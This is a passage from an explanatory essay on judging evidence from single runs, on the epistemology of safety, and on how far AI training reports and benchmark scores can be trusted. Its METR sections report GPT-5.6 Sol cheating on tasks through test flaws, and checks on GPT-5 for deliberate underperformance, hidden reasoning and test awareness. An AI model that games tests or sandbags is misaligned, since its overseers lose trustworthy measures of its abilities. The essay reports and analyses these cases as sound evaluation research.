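The chemist can learn only a limited amount from one successful run about how often the recipe works. Suppose she starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If the true rate is *p*, a single run succeeds with probability *p*, so after one success she should weight each possible rate in proportion to its size. A rate of 80 percent becomes four times as credible as a rate of 20 percent. The probability that the true rate is below *x* is then *x*², which equals 0.05 when *x* is about 0.22. There is therefore still a 5 percent chance that the recipe works less than about 22 percent of the time. The weighted average of the possible rates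 is 2/3.

After a second run also succeeds, the probability that the rate is below *x* becomes *x*³. The expected rate rises to 3/4, and the rate now has only a 5 percent chance of being below 37 percent.

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Expected success rate | 5% chance that the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 22% |
| 2 | 75% | 37% |
| 5 | 86% | 61% |
| 10 | 92% | 76% |
| 28 | 97% | 90% |

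These figures assume that the runs are independent, that the success rate is constant, and that the laboratory would have reported its failures too. One success chosen from many runs is much weaker evidence. The figures also depend heavily on the starting belief. A chemist who thinks most new recipes are unreliable might start with an expected success rate of 10 percent. With a common choice of prior, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, a single success raises this only to 18 percent.

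In other cases, one run is nearly enough. A chemist who melts a pure sample of a metal for the first time can reasonably expect other pure samples to melt at the same temperature, because samples of one element normally behave alike. If she were certain that a recipe either always works or never works, one genuine success would show that it always works. An inference from one run to a method is therefore only as good as the reader's reasons to think the method's runs are alike. Those reasons are weaker when chance plays a larger part, as in training an AI model, where results can vary with the random seed, the number that sets the program's random choices.

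### Whether reproducibility is a form of safety

Reproducibility and safety are both about what would have happened if things had gone slightly differently. Philosophers test a belief for safety by imagining such situations, and a colleague who mixes fresh solutions on another night creates a real one. If crystals keep forming when the batch, technician and weather change, the first success probably didn't depend on any of them. A belief in the recipe based on ten such runs is much less likely to be true by luck than one based on the first run alone.

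Repetition can be evidence of safety, but a reproducible result can still lead to a false belief. In September 2011, the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, near Geneva, to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The physicists repeated the measurement that autumn with much shorter pulses of particles and got nearly the same figure. The early arrival turned out to be an error, caused mainly by a badly connected fibre-optic cable that had affected both measurements.

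A belief can also be safe because the observation was good, even if nobody can reproduce the event. This is true of LIGO's detection of the gravitational wave GW150914, and of a hospital's count of deaths in an epidemic if several people kept separate records and compared them.

In a third case, a laboratory invents a recipe without mixing anything, and the recipe happens to produce crystals for everyone who later tries it. A reader who believed the invented report before anyone tried the recipe was right by luck and didn't know that it worked. But the recipe would also have worked in every close world, so the reader's belief that it works could not easily have been false and counts as safe on the simple definition.

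A wider definition, which Pritchard suggested in 2009, avoids this result by considering every belief that the same way of forming beliefs would produce. A laboratory that invents recipes could easily have invented a useless one, and the reader would have believed that one too. Hiller and Neta (2007) argued in *Safety and epistemic luck* that safety does not properly express the idea that knowledge excludes luck. They then proposed an alternative in the same spirit and found that it also failed.

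### Attacks on safety and a defence

Sosa introduced safety partly to explain a case in which someone in a tall building drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. The person seems to know this. Nozick's rival condition, sensitivity, requires that the person would not have believed it if it had been false. Sensitivity wrongly rules out knowledge here, because if the bag had caught on something, the person would still have expected it to arrive. Sosa thought safety allowed for knowledge in this case, since bags hardly ever get stuck.

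Fett objects that something can be very unlikely and still close, as Pritchard said about winning the lottery. The bag would get stuck if just one piece of the chute's metal wall came loose. If that world is close, the belief about the bag is unsafe and so doesn't count as knowledge under the safety condition, which was meant to handle this very case. Pritchard answers that the belief is safe if the bag could get stuck only after a significant change in the circumstances. That may be true of a well-maintained chute, but the answer depends mostly on what counts as "significant". The same difficulty arises for laboratory reports, because a label on the wrong flask is a small change and could spoil almost any result.

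Other critics describe beliefs that seem to be knowledge even though they could easily have been false. In a case that Juan Comesaña published in 2005, Andy is giving a Halloween party and has asked Judy to stand at a crossroads and direct guests to his house. He doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to phone Andy, who will move the party elsewhere. A guest called Juan nearly dresses up as Michael but decides against it. Judy gives him directions, and he seems to know where the party is. But if he had worn the costume, Judy would have given him the same directions and Andy would have moved the party, so Juan's belief would have been false.

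Defenders of safety reply that Juan formed his belief by relying on a sincere guide. If he had come as Michael, Judy would have been deceiving him, so he would have formed his belief in a different way and that possibility doesn't count. This reply is reasonable, since people also judge a compass by how it works away from strong magnets. But if defenders could include anything they liked in the way a belief was formed, every true belief would be safe. They can exclude the fact that the belief is about, but they still need a rule for everything else. Suppose a careful technician wrote the crystal report and a careless one nearly took her shift. The reader's belief may be unsafe if we describe the reader as trusting the laboratory, and safe if we describe the reader as trusting a report by the careful technician. The definition of safety doesn't settle which description is right.

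Guindon (2025), in *Luck and normative achievements*, challenges the reasons for accepting safety. Its supporters often cite the case of Henry, who is driving through a district full of papier-mâché barns and happens to look at the only real one. They say that safety is correct because it explains why Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. But when asked why he doesn't know, they answer that his belief could easily have been false, which assumes that safety is correct. Guindon also cites evidence that people disagree about such cases, with older people less willing than younger ones to say that Henry knows.

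Guindon then compares knowledge with justified belief. One juror concludes that a defendant is guilty because the evidence makes it overwhelmingly likely. Another has the same evidence but relies on tea leaves to judge that it makes guilt likely. Only the first juror's belief is justified, so justification excludes some kinds of luck. But her belief would still be justified if she had very nearly consulted the tea leaves herself, so a belief can be justified even when the believer could easily have gone wrong. Guindon argues that at least some knowledge is the same kind of achievement and should be compatible with the same luck, but grants that this does not strictly follow. Unlike justified belief, knowledge requires truth, which may be a reason to treat luck in reaching the truth more strictly.

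A reader who only wants to decide whether to believe the crystal report doesn't need to settle this dispute, because her belief can be justified without being safe. She can't tell from the report whether the camera was stuck that week. But if somebody tells her it was, she has a defeater and should stop relying on the report, even if the crystals did form.

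## Reports of how AI models were trained

A company that trains a large AI model is in much the same position as the crystal laboratory. It carries out a long procedure once, keeps most of the records private and publishes a description. Outsiders can often use the finished model, but they can learn little from it about what data the company trained it on or how many chips it ran.

### What happens in a training run

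A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, known as weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to predict text. Training is the process of finding good values for the weights. It goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers collect text and other data, filter it, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. A program gives the weights random starting values, which depend on the random seed.
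3. The model predicts the next token at each point in a batch of text. The program measures the errors and calculates how to change each weight to reduce them.
4. The program changes the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch, often until it has gone through trillions of tokens. This stage is pre-training.
5. The developer trains the model further on sample answers, on people's judgements of which answers are better, and on tasks that a program can score. This stage is post-training.

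Engineers save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, during training. A full report would cover the data, the amount of computation, the method at each stage and the dates.

### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those for electronic components, recording why and how the data was collected. The same year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents describing a model's intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), Meta then formalised the system card, arguing that risk depends on the data, the model and the product together. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards with their most advanced models, while Google mostly publishes model cards. The documents have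 no standard format, which makes them hard to compare.

Most of a system card is about tests and safeguards, and training may get only a few paragraphs. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, for example, lists the training data as public internet data up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and text that Anthropic generated itself. It names a few training methods, such as human feedback, but does not give the size of the dataset, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. OpenAI withheld the same details about GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety.

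Anthropic's list is probably true, but it would also be true of many other companies' models, so it doesn't tell a reader much. An exact figure is more useful, though riskier for the company to publish. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The model used 37 billion of its parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Dividing by the chip time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is roughly a third of the H800's advertised maximum at a standard precision and a believable rate for a large run. If the result had been twice the maximum, readers would have known that something was wrong.

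This check doesn't prove that DeepSeek reported honestly, since anyone who knows the rule could invent figures that fit it. It also doesn't cover work outside the final run. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million and stated that this left out earlier research and experiments, but many people quoted the figure as the whole cost of the model. IBM estimated that only $2 million of the $10 million cost of its Granite 3 8B model went on the final pre-training run.

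### How much developers disclose

IBM's figures appear in the latest edition of an index that scores companies on 100 pieces of information they could publish. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies scored worst on the materials that went into their models:

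| Company and model | How it acquired data | Properties of the data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% |

The "properties of the data" column covers the data's size, its mix of languages and subjects, whether any third party has access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to assemble the same data. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of this. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computation the final training run used or what the model cost.

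The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the two years' scores are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made several stricter. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher. Some of the decline does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

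A developer that doesn't report how much data it used surely knows the figure, but it may have reasons for withholding it other than having something to hide. Wan and colleagues mention copyright lawsuits, which discourage companies from describing their data, and the commercial value of knowing how much computing power a rival has. A missing figure is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. A high score is also limited as evidence, because companies earn it by publishing information, and it doesn't establish that the information is correct.

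### Why outsiders cannot rerun a frontier run

A frontier run is a training run that produces one of the most capable models of its time. Four of the obstacles that stop readers from repeating other studies apply to it at once.

Almost no one can afford to repeat the training of a leading AI model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A few rival companies could pay that much, but they don't have OpenAI's data. A list of websites would not be enough to recreate it, because pages change and the result depends on how engineers filtered them. Developers also release most models without the code used to build them, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, only IBM released code that lets outsiders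 train its model.

Therefore, only people inside the company can reproduce the training. A rival can attempt a loose replication with its own data. Getting a similar model would support the claim that the method works, but not the first company's account of what data it used.

The fourth obstacle is chance, which can affect even an engineer who has the company's own data, code and chips.

### How identical code can produce different models

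In ordinary arithmetic, the order in which people add numbers makes no difference to the total. On a computer it can, because the computer rounds after each step. Programs commonly store numbers with about 16 significant digits. Suppose one has to add 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtract 10<sup>20</sup>:

1. The exact sum of 0.1 and 10<sup>20</sup> has 22 significant digits, too many to store.
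2. Near 10<sup>20</sup>, the numbers that the computer can store are 16,384 apart, so it rounds the sum back to 10<sup>20</sup>.
3. Subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> leaves 0.

If the computer subtracts first, it gets 10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0, and adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The second answer is right, and the first has lost the 0.1.

Training involves a huge number of sums, so AI chips often save time by using numbers with only two or three significant digits. A chip divides a long sum among many small processors and then combines their partial results. The order may depend on which processor finishes first, how many chips share the work, or the software version. Because the results are rounded along the way, two runs that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different totals.

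The differences are usually tiny at first, but each total affects the next change to the weights, and the program calculates the following change from those slightly different weights. After many thousands of steps, two runs of the same code on the same data can end with clearly different weights. The two models may be about equally good on average and still answer particular questions differently.

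### Why a fingerprint does not confirm a training report

Software engineers can check that a program came from its published source code by having a second party build it again and compare the hashes of the two files. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one digit of the file almost always produces a completely different hash. If the hashes match, nobody inserted anything during the first build.

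Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, explain why repeating the process and comparing hashes fails for trained models. Suppose an attacker gets into a company's computers and trains a model with a hidden fault, and the model still carries valid paperwork. An auditor who repeated the training on clean machines would get a different hash, but would also have got one if there had been no attack. The mismatch therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and isn't evidence either way. A published hash can show that a user has downloaded the file the company released, but not how the company made it.

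Engineers can make training more reproducible by forcing a program to add numbers in a fixed order, though this slows the program. Levanter, a training program that Stanford researchers released in 2023, was designed to give exactly the same weights each time on the same type of hardware. Cesarano and Monperrus's description of training as "inherently non-reproducible" is therefore too strong.

Work in 2025 made this approach more practical. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave one model the same request 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. They traced the differences mainly to the server, which handled requests in groups and added numbers in a different order depending on the size of the group. After they rewrote those calculations so that group size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were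 identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with the rewritten calculations, compared with 26 seconds normally. The experiment used a finished model, but the same changes help with training methods in which the model learns from its own answers. The same year, Gensyn, another company, published a set of operations that give identical results on different types of chip.

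A developer who plans ahead can now make fingerprints much more informative. An auditor with the data and code could repeat a short stretch of training between two checkpoints and check for an exact match, as some proposals for proofs of training require. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest a more modest approach: using hashes to check the steps that already give the same output every time, such as data preparation, and seeking other assurances for the training itself. Neither approach helps a reader who has only the system card. Exact arithmetic removes one obstacle to reproducing a training run, but secrecy and expense remain.

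### How much results vary between random seeds

Even with exact arithmetic, an engineer has to pick a random seed, which usually determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Another seed would have produced a different model. Researchers can estimate how much this matters by repeating a run with only the seed changed. When a finished model is tested, a seed also determines which of several likely words it picks.

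In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied how seeds affect test scores. They ran nine finished models 20 times each on sets of mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their typical distance from the average, was 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on two competition sets with only 30 and 40 questions, where one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 and 2.5 points respectively. Running the same model on different computer clusters also changed its score, by up to 8 percent.

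Some published claims about training did not hold up when the models were retested. The paper on OpenRS, a training method, had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several sets of problems. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on one of the competition sets, the original model scored 28.7 percent and the three OpenRS versions scored between 28.9 and 31.3 percent, a difference well within the random variation between runs. Another method, DeepScaleR, raised the score to 37.0 percent, and its improvement held up across the tests.

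Studies that vary the training seed have found anything from very small differences to large ones:

- *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pre-training runs to an existing family of small models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable, with some exceptions.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on many tests varied greatly between seeds, even when the data came in the same order and only the starting weights differed.
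- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) covers further training of an existing model, with everything fixed except the seed. A test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3.4 points from the choice of questions alone, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds. An added training stage improved them by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. On a separate test of grammar, the effect of the same stage ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

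The last study helps explain why the others disagree. An average over many tests tends to be steady because lucky and unlucky scores partly cancel out, while a score on one narrow skill can vary a lot. Readers should therefore be more cautious about a surprising result on a single test than about a broad average.

Suppose the scores of repeated training runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a company runs an old and a new method once each and reports that the new one scored 2 points higher. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. If the new method were no better, it would still score at least 2 points higher about one time in four. The report is therefore only modest evidence that the new method is better, even if both scores are accurate.

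Variation between training runs doesn't cast doubt on a report of what one model scored, because even a lucky run did produce that score. The report becomes misleading when a company or its readers treat the run as typical. Nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier models vary from run to run, because the studies used much smaller models and a developer who can barely afford one run will not pay to repeat it ten times.

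### The dispute over Google's chip-design method

In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that they had trained an AI system to arrange the parts of a computer chip. A designer has to place large blocks, mostly memory, so that the wires between them are short and not too crowded. Google's system placed the blocks one at a time, received a score for the finished layout, and adjusted itself to get better scores. The researchers pre-trained it on other chip designs, then trained it further on the chip it was to lay out. They reported that in less than six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, and that Google had used it on its own AI chips, known as TPUs.

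Other people could not repeat the main comparison because Google kept the TPU designs secret. It released code for the method in early 2022, but supplied part of the software only in a form that people could run but not read.

Some researchers inside Google also had doubts. A team that included Satrajit Chatterjee wrote a paper arguing that older methods did as well or better. Google declined to publish the paper, saying it did not meet the company's standards, and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued for wrongful dismissal.

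Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported the best-known outside test in March 2023. They rebuilt the unreadable parts of the software and tried the method on publicly available chip designs. They compared it with commercial software and with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly those that improve it. The older methods usually did better. Kahng had written an approving commentary for *Nature* when the original paper came out. He withdrew it in September 2023, and the journal added a note warning that others had questioned the paper's claims.

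Goldie and Mirhoseini objected that the San Diego team had not tested their method. They set out the case at length in November 2024, with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and made four main complaints:

- The team had skipped pre-training, so the system began each chip with no experience.
- It had used a twentieth as many of the processes that gather practice attempts, and half as many graphics chips.
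- It had stopped training before the system finished improving.
- Its test designs used older manufacturing technology than modern chips.

The first complaint is serious because learning from earlier chips was a central part of the published method, but the San Diego team had a reasonable answer. Google had written in its instructions for the code that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the paper's on one public design. Google also did not release a pre-trained version of the system until 2024, so before then outsiders would have had to do the pre-training themselves, without Google's designs.

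*Nature* finished its review in September 2024, removed the warning and published an addendum by the authors with more detail about the method. The paper remains published, and Google states that it has used the system on several generations of TPUs. But Igor Markov, who works for the chip-software company Synopsys, published a long critique in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024, and the San Diego group published an updated assessment in 2025 that still favoured the older methods. Both sides have interests at stake, since Google wants credit for the method and Synopsys sells competing tools.

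Each side can say that the other ran the comparison badly, as in the experimenter's regress, but here the disagreement is mostly about testable things. Both sides could agree on modern designs, a time limit and an amount of computing power, and let each method's supporters tune it. Readers already have good reason to believe that Google used the system to lay out real chips, since many Google engineers would know if that were false. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that the system beats the best alternatives has much weaker support. It depends on a comparison on secret designs, and the outside tests that went against it left out part of the method.

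### What a fully open run lets a reader establish

The San Diego team's job would have been easier if Google had published everything. A few AI developers do, but "open" usually means only that people can download a model's weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together.

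The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, did the same with Olmo 3 in November 2025. It published two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with about six trillion tokens of training data, the code, and checkpoints from each stage. It estimated that the larger model took about eight weeks to train on 1,024 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million to rent for that time.

Few readers could pay for a full rerun, but they can check a lot without one. They can count the tokens and see whether the total matches the report. They can search the data for test questions to find out whether the model had seen the answers. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed such overlap. Readers can also train briefly from one checkpoint on the published data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The weights will not match perfectly without exact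 arithmetic, but if the published model had learned from other data, the retrained weights would probably drift away from the published ones. Repeating one percent of the run would cost roughly $30,000.

Such a test makes it hard for the institute to publish one dataset and secretly use another. It doesn't show how many earlier attempts the institute abandoned, or whether another random seed would have produced a much better or worse model. Readers still depend on what the institute chooses to tell them about those points, though an institute that invites people to check the rest of its account has more to lose by misleading them.

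## Reports of how AI models performed in tests

Few outsiders can repeat the training of a frontier model, but many can test the finished model. Developers and outside evaluators usually report these tests as scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score depends on many choices by the tester as well as on the model, so two testers who make different choices can report very different scores for the same model without either report being false.

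### What a score depends on

A score depends on the model version, the harness (the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions), the settings and wording, the budget, the scoring rule, and whether the tasks had leaked into the model's training data.

One name can cover several versions of a model. In 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two versions of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's system card, the ordinary version refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tests. A version trained to comply with such requests did better than experienced people on some of them. Readers who want to know what the public can get from GPT-5 need the first result, and those worried about stolen weights need the second. Even the tester may be unsure which version it has. In November 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.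 The day after METR learned which checkpoint was final, it heard that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, so it had to collect new results.

A test score can depend as much on the harness as on the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other companies' models. Only the higher score supports OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. But a developer's own software doesn't always help. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seemed to do considerably worse on METR's tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness than in METR's, although METR could not run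 exactly the same tasks in both.

Settings and the choice of tasks can decide a close comparison. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had scored 74.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. OpenAI used a medium setting for the length of the model's answers, whereas the safety tests in its system card used the maximum. It also ran only the 477 problems that worked on its computers. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been from about 71 to 76 percent, depending on how it would have done on the other 23. Two days earlier, Anthropic had claimed 74.5 percent on all 500 for its model, so the two announcements did not show which model was ahead.

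A larger token budget often raises a model's score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the test did not reach the model's limit. Testing with too few attempts can also understate what a model can do. An earlier OpenAI system failed all 16 attempts at one simulated break-in, then succeeded once in 30 new attempts. If its true success rate was 1 in 30, it had about a 58 percent chance of failing all of the first 16.

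The margin of error beside a score rarely covers every source of uncertainty. The intervals in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reflect how much the results varied when the model tried the same problems again, but not how much they would change with different problems. OpenAI warned that such intervals can be too narrow, especially for small sets of problems.

### Three scoring rules and three time horizons

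METR summarises a model's ability at software tasks as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model would complete half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs. After running the model on many tasks, METR fits a curve that can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

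In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating it meant gaining a pass through a flaw in the test or a forbidden method, instead of doing the work. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
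| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The estimates differ so much partly because the tests include few long tasks. In the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. The results on those tasks largely determine where the curve falls to one half. If the model passes most of them, the curve reaches one half only at task lengths far beyond any that METR tested.

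No rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheated is clearly right. Counting such an attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding such attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks.

Scoring affected the estimates less for earlier models. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2 hours 40 minutes when cheating counted as failure and 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted as success. Human review reduced the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to 6, according to OpenAI's playbook.

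METR did not consider any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So the published time horizon was not the main evidence for them, and some of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was judging.

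### How METR reached its conclusions about GPT-5

METR had also relied on OpenAI for part of its GPT-5 evaluation in August 2025. Over three weeks, METR ran the model on its tasks and, in some tests, read the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about how it had trained the model and what its staff knew.

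METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times faster, to mislead its developers seriously about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to keep itself running independently of people. It also thought these conclusions would survive one more modest improvement in the model. The system card summarises the grounds, which divide as follows:

| What METR needed to establish | What METR observed | What it took from OpenAI |
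|---|---|---|
| How long a software task GPT-5 could do | A time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes | Nothing beyond access to the model |
| That the tests had not greatly understated its ability | At least seven tasks that the model never completed, for reasons METR judged genuine | That nobody had suppressed relevant abilities, and that OpenAI knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance |
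| That the model was not underperforming on purpose | No clear evidence of this in 789 runs that a monitoring program reviewed | That training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning |
| That a modest further improvement would also be safe | A result in line with the long-term trend | That this trend fitted the growth in training computation, and that OpenAI knew of no evidence against METR's main results |

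None of the conclusions rests on OpenAI's word alone. The conclusion about misleading developers depends on it most, because a model trained to hide its reasoning could produce the same innocent-looking traces. METR had also found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test, and once named the exact task. The conclusion about research speed depends less on OpenAI's word, because a model that needed help with two-hour tasks could speed up researchers tenfold only if it had been hiding a great deal of ability.

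METR said in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to its questions made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. This is reasonable because, although OpenAI had an interest in giving reassuring answers, many employees would have known if a specific answer was false, and silence is more informative after a question than when nobody has asked. Still, an honest company can be wrong about its own model, and "no known evidence" may mean that nobody looked. In its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said it had not verified similar answers and was assuming they were true.

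OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to review and approve the GPT-5 report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted: the checklist's specific wording and further details about it, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone. According to the more explicit November report, METR understood OpenAI's review as a check for confidential material, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. Readers could therefore trust that METR believed what it wrote, but had less reason to assume that an alarming conclusion would have been published.

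### What METR could publish in 2026

METR's position improved during 2026, though unevenly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None had the right to approve the public report, but each could remove private information about itself or leave the project without anyone announcing it. METR admitted that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. In June, OpenAI again had the right to approve a METR report, this time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

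METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free computing and free access to their models. It would therefore be hard for METR to work without their cooperation, even if it has no financial reason to please them.

In October Anthropic announced much broader access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risk, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these publicly without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some relevant information would help malicious users or competitors, so instead of publishing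 it, the company lets outsiders examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions.

The first major result came from a separate project that had begun earlier. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It opens with the statement that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster.

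METR had more information and more freedom to publish for the November assessment than for the GPT-5 report, but readers can see much less of what it saw. They therefore have to rely more on METR's record, which includes public disagreements with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers have more reason to believe METR's reassuring findings because it also publishes critical ones.

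### A leaderboard with private entries

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from game results. Companies advertise high ratings. The leaderboard looks hard to manipulate because anyone can vote.

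*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site had let a few companies test many unreleased versions privately and choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Choosing the highest of many scores favours versions that got lucky. To show how much luck affected the ratings, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies received different ratings, and other models ranked between them.

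LMArena's operators replied that any developer could test versions privately, and that those who tested more had not treated others unfairly. They also said they published a rating only for the model a company released, and kept collecting new votes on it. This answers the objection about luck well, because a version that won by luck should fall back as new votes come in. It answers the objection about tailoring less well, because a company that tries 27 versions can find the one whose style voters like best, and new votes will confirm that they like it without showing that it is better at anything else.

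The problem with Llama 4 was simpler. The version that reached second place was an experimental one, adjusted for conversation, and differed from the one Meta let people download. When the site later rated the downloadable version, it came 32nd. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules. Both sides in the wider dispute had interests, since several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the site needs developers to take part. Whatever the critics' motives or the site's good faith, a reader needs a published count to know how many private versions preceded a particular rating.

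### Figures that a company measures about itself

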